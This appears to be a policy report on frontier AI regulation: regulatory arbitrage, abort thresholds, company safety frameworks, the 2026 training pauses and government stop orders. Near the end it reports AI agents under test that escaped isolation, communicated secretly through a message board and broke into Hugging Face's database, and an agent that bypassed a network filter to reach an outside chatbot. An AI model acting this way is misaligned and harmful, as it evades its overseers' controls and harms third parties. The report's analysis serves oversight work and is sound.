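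A place-based rule with a power to stop a model everywhere is the most vulnerable to arbitrage, because the company can escape it by moving and keep all its customers. If moving costs €0.3 billion, a one-in-forty chance of the €12 billion stop would justify the move even if complying with the rule cost nothing. A market-based rule with a worldwide stop is less vulnerable, provided that the market is large compared with what the company would lose in the rest of the world. A market-based rule with a local stop is the hardest to escape profitably, but the model keeps running everywhere else and can still be used to attack computers in the country that stopped it.

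## Whether AI developers choose jurisdictions by their rules

Companies may not leave a jurisdiction even when leaving would be profitable. There is fairly good evidence about products that developers have withheld from a market, and a long record of threats and complaints, but very little evidence about actual moves. Withheld products show that a company will give up customers, at least for a while, to avoid a rule. Threats are mostly evidence of what the company wants legislators to believe. To show that a developer had sought weaker rules, we would need evidence that it had changed where it trains its models or employs its researchers, and a reason to link the change to the rules.

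### Delayed and withheld models

The most systematic study of withheld products is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

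The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). These add up to roughly the 68 cases in the dataset, so the study seems to count a model twice if its developer held it back in both places. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases (82%) to regulation, though not necessarily to regulation alone. They attributed nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready.

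Most of the regulatory cases seem to involve data protection law, especially how it applies to training on personal data. Products that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text products. Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. In 2024 it told Europeans it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected, but paused the plan when Ireland's Data Protection Commission intervened. According to CEPA, a think tank, Meta then decided not to launch a new multimodal Llama model in Europe, blaming the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

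The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so the text of the law alone is unlikely to explain the gap between their delay rates. GovAI attributes the gap to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to European regulators being slow to clarify how the law applies to language models. Delays have also become rarer in both places, perhaps partly because regulators eventually clarified this. This suggests that developers may mind an unclear rule as much as a strict one.

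The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented a release. This is weak reassurance, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. A company that planned to withhold its models once fines became possible would not show up in the dataset.

GovAI's reports receive extensive feedback but not formal peer review, and the attributions depend on public information, which presumably includes the companies' own explanations. Euronews (2026) reported that technology companies increasingly name EU rules as the main reason for late or missing products. The laws they cite most are data protection law, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. The 82% figure may be too high, because a company that wants a law weakened has a reason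 to blame it for a delay that would have happened anyway. It could also be too low, because companies don't have to explain why a product is late or missing.

The headline rates also count minor and flagship models equally, and delays have been slight for flagships. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many benchmarks. The EU had to wait once, when the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, but European software developers could use the model through its programming interface from the day of the American release.

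GovAI found no public release in the first five months of 2026 that any of the four companies delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK. However, companies offered some of their most sensitive models, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. A count of public releases is a poor measure of access to such models. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation, citing the June export-control directive.

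The evidence since the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August is less clear. In September, Apple launched a new version of its Siri assistant but withheld it "initially" from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU. The restriction did not apply to the UK, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Apple did not give its exact reasons, but an analyst told ITPro that parts of its platforms, such as the private cloud that processes users' requests, were too closed to comply with EU rules. Apple also withheld the features in China while it worked through the requirements there.

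Apple developed the features in partnership with Google, and the dispute seems to be about how open Apple's platform has to be, which has little to do with whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Apple's decision therefore should not count as a reaction to the AI Act's safety duties. It does show that a large company will launch a major AI product without releasing it in the EU, and that it can treat the UK differently when it does. Neither Apple's decision nor the delays that GovAI counted changed where anyone trained a model.

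### Signing and refusing the Code of Practice

Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, so it gave developers a fairly easy way to show what they thought of European safety rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI, the only company to sign in part, accepted the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risk, but rejected those on transparency and copyright. It complained that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Its choice suggests that safety duties are not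 what developers most want to escape.

OpenAI lobbied the Commission to weaken the Code before committing to it, according to the trade publication PYMNTS, so a signature does not show that a company likes the rules. After committing, OpenAI wanted other governments to follow the same model. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that it had been the first American company to announce that it would sign. It asked the state not to duplicate or contradict the requirements of similar democratic regimes.

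The letter proposed that developers who complied with certain federal or international frameworks should have a "safe harbor" from California's requirements. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called this "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage". The letter was primarily lobbying, but the criticism has some merit. If a state accepts compliance with any of several frameworks, a developer can pick the easiest without moving any employees. The harm would depend on which frameworks qualify. The EU Code is more demanding than California's law in most respects, while a voluntary testing agreement with a federal agency might require much less.

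California passed its law the following month without a general exemption of that kind. OpenAI now publishes a governance framework explaining how its practices meet both the California law and the EU Code. This is modest evidence for the Brussels effect, at least in compliance documents.

A company can also stay in the market and comply only partly. When enforcement began, AIAL, a research group in Dublin, looked for the summaries of training content that the AI Act requires developers to publish. Many were missing, according to its report *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The researchers found the pages with Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summaries more or less by accident, and OpenAI's was among its general help pages. Some of the missing summaries may not be breaches, because developers of older models have until August 2027 to publish them.

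In late August the Commission sent requests for information about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some Chinese, and by October it was reviewing the replies. According to Arab48, the Commission has not named the companies, and a request does not imply a violation. How the Commission treats these replies may matter more to developers' later choices than the text of the Act. If it tolerates weak compliance, a developer can keep its European customers with little effort and has no reason to consider leaving.

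### Threats to leave

In May 2023, while EU legislators were negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with it but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company was also lobbying EU officials for lighter provisions. It has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich.

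Similar warnings arose in California in 2024 over Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that this made no sense, because the bill would cover any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Kwon was treating a market-based rule as if it were place-based. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so the case doesn't show whether developers would have left.

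The state then passed the milder SB 53, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters there. CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* contrasts OpenAI's current position with earlier industry warnings that state rules might encourage companies to develop elsewhere. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised what the laws in California, New York and Illinois have in common: published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, objected mainly to a "patchwork" of differing state laws.

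In August, OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53. Fortune (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, as saying the additions could create a regulatory "moat". OpenAI can afford more safety staff and monitoring technology, whereas a smaller rival may struggle. The California effect works through this kind of advantage. That does not make the proposed rules bad, but it means a company's support for regulation is no less self-interested than its opposition.

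The older argument that regulation drives AI development abroad still appears occasionally. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety rules but says they must not end up "driving innovation overseas". He does not say which developer might move, or where.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, to evaluate the most capable ones before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The proposal would also override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI's support for publishing frameworks and reporting incidents is therefore weak evidence of how it would react to an authority that could halt its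 flagship model. Lehane's September statement goes further than this domestic proposal by calling for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

OpenAI's case for common standards is much more about competition between companies than between countries. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that common standards would let companies keep building more capable models without disadvantaging the cautious ones. As an example, OpenAI cites its decision to suspend the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It says the suspension put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

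A company that pauses when the law does not require it would lose ground to its competitors even if every laboratory were in the same city and subject to the same law. A common standard could solve that problem even if no developer had ever moved to a lenient jurisdiction, so a developer's wish for common standards isn't evidence that developers choose jurisdictions for their weak rules.

### Where frontier developers work

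The leading American developers have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, though OpenAI and Anthropic also employ researchers in London, where Google DeepMind has its head office. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer of large models.

Most of the big training clusters are in the US but outside the three states with frontier AI laws. OpenAI uses one in Abilene, Texas. Amazon built one for Anthropic in Indiana, and Meta has chosen sites in Ohio and Louisiana. Land and electricity are a simpler explanation for these locations than arbitrage. A cluster needs a great deal of both, and they are easier to get in Texas or Louisiana than in San Francisco. Work on these clusters also began before SB 53 became law, and a data centre in Texas does not exempt a developer from rules that apply when Californians can use the model.

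Nobody seems to have published good estimates of where each company's computing power is, but Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, says that the US controls about three-quarters of the world's frontier AI compute and attracts nearly ten times as much private AI investment as the EU. American companies also supply around 70% of Europe's cloud market. A developer that moved its offices to Europe would probably still rent computers that were in the US or owned by an American company.

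*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the American government could stop a developer from moving abroad. To escape American control, a company would need to take its chips, money, staff and intellectual property with it. The president can restrict exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, and shipping a company's own chips abroad counts as an export. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, he can also block transactions in which foreigners have an interest if he declares an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. According to the essay, courts would probably read that condition broadly. A company could hardly prepare the move in secret, because it would involve hundreds or thousands of employees. Banks and cloud providers that helped would also face penalties.

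The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again, but it would lose most of its computing power, its American investors and any technology it could not legally take with it. Building data centres abroad in advance would not fully solve this, because the US government could press chip manufacturers to stop supplying them by threatening the manufacturers' access to American equipment and software. The essay concludes that a departing developer would probably lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead, and that the threat to relocate is therefore not credible.

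One reader of the essay objected that the administration has allowed chip sales to China, which suggests that it is not always so protective. The essay replies that Nvidia's sales bring profits and tax revenue to the US, whereas a departing developer would take them away. Another reader doubted that export rules cover model weights. The June directive has since used export controls to restrict access to models, so a company that wants to leave can rely less on that doubt.

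A more serious objection is that a company does not have to own data centres, so it could move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting computers in the US. The essay answers that the US government would still have power over it. That is true, but it matters only to a company trying to escape that government altogether. A developer that wanted to avoid one awkward rule might only need to move its next training run, and the essay does not show that the US government would prevent this. Federal export powers would not stop a move from California to Texas either, although the developer would gain nothing from it under present state laws.

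American developers also have a simpler reason not to move to a more lenient country. The US is already lenient on binding safety rules, and moving would not exempt them from the EU's rules, which apply to models placed on the EU market. We would therefore expect them to stay even if they always chose the regime that was cheapest to comply with. If they stayed after Congress passed a strict law that applied only to models built in America, that would be much stronger evidence that they do not choose jurisdictions by their rules.

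### Austria's invitation to Anthropic

In 2026, Austria reportedly urged the EU to explore ways of attracting Anthropic to establish a stronger presence in Europe. The June directive had interrupted European customers' access to the company's Fable 5 model, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the American government over military uses of its technology. Nobody was offering the company an exemption from the AI Act, and Toma describes the EU's appeal as its legal predictability and the rule of law.

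This is competition between governments, but not a race to the bottom. A developer that has just lost foreign customers overnight because of a government decision might well prefer a strict rule it can read in advance to a light one that officials can quickly override. GovAI's finding about unclear data protection rules suggests something similar. In terms of the earlier calculation, the expected cost of a sudden, unlimited stop can exceed the cost of years of routine compliance.

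The episode is weak evidence that AI developers choose jurisdictions by their rules. A "stronger presence" could mean a bigger office, and Austria's invitation does not show what Anthropic was willing to do. Toma, a business consultant writing an opinion piece, doubts that law could attract frontier development without the chips, cloud capacity and electricity to support it. He writes that a government needs to control only one critical link in the supply chain to have influence over the company, and most of the links are American.

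### The comparison with pollution havens

AI regulation is too new for there to be good studies of relocation. Economists have much more experience with environmental rules, where the worry is that companies move dirty production to "pollution havens", countries with laxer standards. The comparison is useful because most environmental rules apply where production happens, so a chemical plant that moves abroad escapes them and can usually keep its customers.

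Companies do move some activity abroad when rules tighten, but less than the term "regulatory arbitrage" suggests. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that stricter air-quality rules under the Clean Air Act amendments led the American multinationals subject to them to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The companies did not favour developing countries, which one would expect them to do if they were seeking the weakest standards.

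Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied trade rather than investment. They compared 130 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986 and found that net imports from Canada and Mexico grew most in industries where the cost of controlling pollution had risen most. For the average industry, the change they attributed to regulation equalled about 10% of the total growth in trade. Many earlier studies had found little or no effect, partly because they did not account for other differences between heavily regulated industries and the rest.

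Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, help explain why the average effects are small. The industries with the highest pollution-control costs also tend to be the hardest to move, because they depend on heavy plant or must be near their materials and customers. Regulation has a larger effect on trade in industries that can move easily.

Frontier AI has features of both groups. A training cluster is a very large industrial plant that needs its own power supply, but the finished model is a file that a company can copy to another continent in hours, and its staff can work almost anywhere with a good internet connection. Developers also build new clusters every year or two and can choose a new location each time. If strict place-based rules did push development abroad, developers would probably build their next cluster in another country and keep the old one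 running, rather than close a laboratory in San Francisco and reopen it elsewhere. Hanna's multinationals similarly expanded overseas without abandoning the US.

The percentages from studies of factories do not transfer to AI developers, for whom effects of the same size would not necessarily be modest. An average increase of 5% in foreign assets can come from many companies that each shift a little, which a regulator can tolerate. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so if one moved its most dangerous work out of the regulator's reach, it could defeat the purpose of a rule that all the others obeyed.

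So far, companies have kept AI products out of the EU or released them there late, mostly because of data protection law. There is no documented case of a developer moving frontier training or research to another jurisdiction to escape a safety rule. But no government has yet imposed a safety rule that was both burdensome and avoidable by moving, so we can't infer from this record what developers would do if only one country could order them to stop training.

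## What an abort threshold is

An abort threshold is a ground on which a government can order a developer to stop training a model, announced before anyone knows how that model will turn out. A government could instead decide case by case, but that leaves developers guessing. Laws and company policies also use "threshold" for several other things, so the term needs a fairly narrow working definition.

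### The parts of an abort threshold

A complete abort threshold settles six things:

- what someone measures, such as the share of a set of hacking exercises that a model can complete;
- the limit, such as half of the exercises;
- who does the measuring, which could be the developer, a government institute or a licensed laboratory;
- who decides that the model has crossed the limit, and how much discretion they have;
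- what must stop: training, internal use, release, or operation for existing users;
- what allows a restart.

For example, a law might require a government institute to give every new frontier model 40 hacking exercises that the developer has never seen. If the model completes more than 20 without human help, the regulator must order the developer to stop using it internally and not to release it. The order lapses once the institute confirms that the model completes no more than two exercises with the developer's safeguards in place. The numbers are invented, but the rule includes all six parts.

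The other parts of an abort threshold matter as much as the limit, though people tend to argue about the limit. If the developer both takes the measurements and makes the decision, nobody outside the company checks whether it keeps to the threshold. It also matters which activities have to stop, because stopping only release leaves the risks of internal use, and stopping only training leaves existing models in use. Without a condition for restarting, a stop either becomes permanent or ends whenever someone decides it has lasted long enough.

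The EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP is a scope threshold, not an abort threshold, because a developer that crosses it takes on duties but may continue training. A compute figure would be an abort threshold if developers were forbidden to cross it, for example by a treaty that banned training any model with more than 10^27 FLOP.

When a model reaches a capability threshold in a company's safety framework, the company usually has to add safeguards. The threshold works as a conditional abort threshold if the company must also hold the model back until those safeguards are ready. Whether it ever stops a model then depends on how hard the safeguards are to build and who judges whether they are good enough.

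An incident-reporting trigger, such as the one behind California's 15-day deadline, applies after something has gone wrong and requires only a report. A rule could instead require a developer to stop training after an incident, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, but it would not protect people from the first escape.

Shutdown capability is the technical means of carrying out a stop. A company may be able to switch off every copy of a model within a minute but have no rule about when to do it. Conversely, a developer that has published a model's weights may be unable to obey a stop order because thousands of other people have copies.

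### Measuring risk or capability

In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, compares the main things a threshold could measure. It considers compute at best an initial filter for finding models that need closer examination. For a decision as serious as stopping, the choice is mainly between measuring risk and measuring capability.

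A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In the simplest version, expected harm = probability × harm. Suppose the limit is 10 expected deaths a year from biological attacks that a model makes possible. Analysts estimate that 20 people a year will try to use the model to start an epidemic, that its help raises each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected harm is

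20 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 200 deaths a year,

or 20 times the limit. If safeguards block 98% of the attempts, the figure falls to 4 and the developer may release the model. If they block only 90%, the figure is 20 and it may not.

A capability threshold for the same danger is based on what the model can do, not on the number of attackers or casualties. It might be crossed when the model can guide someone with a biology degree through every step of making a dangerous pathogen. Testers can check this, at least roughly, by comparing people who have the model's help with people who don't. They have no comparable way to check a forecast of 20 attackers a year.

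Aviation regulators use risk thresholds. They can require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, because engineers have long records of flights and understand how the parts fail. The Forum says this is much harder for frontier AI because there is little historical data, failures may take forms that nobody has seen, and it is difficult to model how a system will interact with society. The errors also multiply. If the analysts in the example are wrong by a factor of three on each of their three inputs, all in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 27, and the true figure could be 108 deaths a year instead of the 4 they estimated.

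Multiplying probability by harm also hides a value judgement. Ten certain deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths have the same expected harm, but few people would want to regulate them the same way. A risk threshold can address this by setting a separate maximum probability for each level of harm.

Capability thresholds are the most common kind in companies' frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum regards them as an effective compromise while risk estimates remain poor. But they may not account for how people will use the model. A moderately capable model that anyone can use anonymously may be more dangerous than a stronger one available to 50 vetted researchers.

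One way to combine the two is to agree on an acceptable level of risk first and then work out which capabilities would exceed it. The shaky estimates are then used to draft the rule rather than to make every decision under it. That seems a real advantage for an abort threshold, because a developer about to lose a flagship model has a strong incentive to dispute each input to a risk estimate.

Experts seem to agree more about what thresholds should look like than about what should happen when a model crosses one. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), researchers at GovAI, the OECD and Oxford, asked experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. The researchers defined a capability threshold in terms of a model's capabilities and adequate mitigations, and a red line as a capability that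 is unacceptable whatever the mitigations. A red line in this sense is the closest existing term to an unconditional abort threshold, though Schuett and colleagues warn that people also use both terms in other ways.

Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. They widely agreed that compute by itself should not determine whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. Most also thought that a company whose model crosses a threshold should tell the public and key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else the company should do. The survey also asked whether thresholds should be internationally harmonised, but Schuett and colleagues do not list harmonisation among the qualities that had general support.

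The survey has some limits as evidence for thresholds. Schuett and colleagues never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they are. Some participants said unprompted that they doubted their suitability. The answers are also two years old, and since the incidents of 2026 some of these experts may have changed their minds about stopping.

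### What companies have promised

Developers promised to stop at predefined points before any legislature required them to have safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to assess whether their models had reached them, and to publish frameworks explaining how they would respond. They also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

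In the Commitments, companies promised to have an abort threshold, but each company would choose its own measure and limit, judge its own models and decide when to carry on. The Commitments call for input from trusted outsiders, including home governments "as appropriate", but give them no power to decide. Participants in the Oxford survey warned that a company may underestimate a risk, intentionally or not, and so stay below its threshold.

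Of the frameworks, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to a rule for stopping training. It sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is at the Critical level if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to halt, on the advice of an internal safety group. The company also writes the standard for the safeguards, so it controls when development can resume.

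The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before general release. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use. The review mainly delays releases rather than training runs.

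Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, starts from outcomes such as a large biological attack and describes scenarios that could lead to them. If a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, Meta stops development and restricts access to a small group of experts. If the model would help significantly but not uniquely enable the scenario, Meta does not release the model until the risk has been reduced.

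All these companies left themselves a way out of their commitments in case competitors did not show the same restraint. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that its decision to adopt its protocols may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones. The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework has much the same effect, because Meta's model no longer uniquely enables an attack once a rival's model also enables it.

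Anthropic had a similar clause about its safeguards, but it had also pledged to pause if those safeguards could not keep up with a model's capabilities. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

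California's law had been in force since January but did not prevent this, because it lets developers rewrite their frameworks as long as they publish the changes. If a company can delete a threshold just as a model approaches it, the threshold is only weakly fixed in advance.

The clauses about rivals are defensible. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, one more such model adds fairly little risk, while a company that stops loses its customers and its influence over the industry. But the clauses also make each company's promise depend on all the others. Suppose four companies would each respect their thresholds with a probability of 90%, independently of one another, and a breach by any one releases the rest from their promises. The probability that all four respect their thresholds is 0.9^4, or about 66%. In roughly one case in three, every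 company would end up past its threshold.

The actual clauses are less automatic than this. OpenAI, for example, must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI makes that judgement itself, while a competitor is taking its customers.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

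OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed work on their most advanced models in 2026, so we can check whether thresholds set in advance were part of the reason.

In one case, a published threshold contributed to a partial pause. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, while work that met them could continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classed the model as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, and the company began releasing it two days later with restrictions on its cyber capabilities. The threshold led to more safeguards and some delay.

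OpenAI's broader pauses followed incidents. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

In September, OpenAI suspended other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites.

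OpenAI does not appear to have announced beforehand that such events would stop training. It said it would resume once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, but only OpenAI can tell when it has met that condition. Different managers might have treated the same events as faults to fix while training continued. These pauses are better described as management judgement in response to incidents.

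The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify because tests played a part. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to concerns raised by OpenAI researchers. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had performed worse in safety tests.

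The public record does not show whether OpenAI had set a pass mark before it saw the results. A pass mark set in advance would have been a working abort threshold for release, whereas a decision by managers that the scores looked too bad would have been a judgement, though possibly a very good one. According to KTVU's summary, OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, which sounds more like a judgement than the application of a fixed limit.

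Anthropic's delay followed neither an incident nor, apparently, a test result. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had moved the pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next model from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage in which Amodei explains why. Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. (Alignment here means how reliably a model behaves as people intend.)

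A company that stops because it does not yet meet a standard it has set is using a criterion, but one written for the occasion. Anthropic's delay in training its latest model will last at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The reports mention no score that would determine when training could resume. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps that it hopes to formalise over time, and the delay seems to fit that description too.

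The reports also differ on what has stopped. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, presents the delay as a pause in both the release and the training of the next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes two separate measures, a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a later start to pretraining. Neither measure would stop the company's research.

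Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The estimate comes from a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, and he thinks it is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same six weeks very substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead while research elsewhere in the company and at its rivals continues almost as before.

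Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the delay is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of employees, who may be able to check. But the company has not published the standard it is trying to meet, so it is unclear what they would check the delay against.

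Anthropic will also try a rule with a definite trigger, under which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop future ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, considerably more than the effect he gives for the six-week delay. The rule should be easier to verify because it needs no judgement about how dangerous a model is. But the wait ends after 14 days whatever anyone has learned about the model, so it is a fixed delay and not an abort threshold.

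The broadest promise in Amodei's essay has the opposite defect, because it covers everything the company does, but the only test is what Anthropic believes. He writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

### A proposed limit on perplexity

On 22 November, eight days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something closer to an abort threshold for the whole industry. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone (proposal quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). One possible milestone is a successor to the current way of monitoring models, which relies on reading the reasoning they write out before they answer.

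The limit would be based on perplexity "and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. Its logarithm is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%. OpenAI says transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged below 0.8. Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

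This idea is attractive as an abort threshold because developers could apply it to dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Unlike most promises to stop, it also includes a condition for restarting. But it does not yet have a limit. Exame points out that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the ceiling that Pachocki wants the industry to adopt. He also has not settled who would measure the scores or decide that a developer had crossed the limit.

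The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln(p) adding up to 700 over the whole text. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70, while one that divides it into 1,250 scores 0.56. The second model then seems far past a limit that the first has only just reached.

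Developers could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to use the same text. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its internal code. If OpenAI shared the sample with competitors, they could train on it and spoil the test.

More seriously, perplexity covers only pretraining. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training, including training models to reason at length before answering, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of it.

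## Who can order an AI model stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic can end their own pauses whenever their managers are satisfied. A stop order takes that decision away from the company, because it is a binding instruction from an authority to suspend, restrict, withdraw or shut down a model. EU law provides for such orders, though the Commission does not appear to have issued one. The US has no such law, but its government forced a stop in June 2026 using export controls. The UK has no power designed for stopping a model, and its ministers have resisted calls for one.

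Bills in Congress and Parliament would change who can stop a model and on what grounds. An incident from July is a useful case for judging them because it involved a leading developer, a real victim and models still being tested.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a message board. They reportedly exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that OpenAI admitted a combination of its models had gained access to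 Hugging Face's production database.

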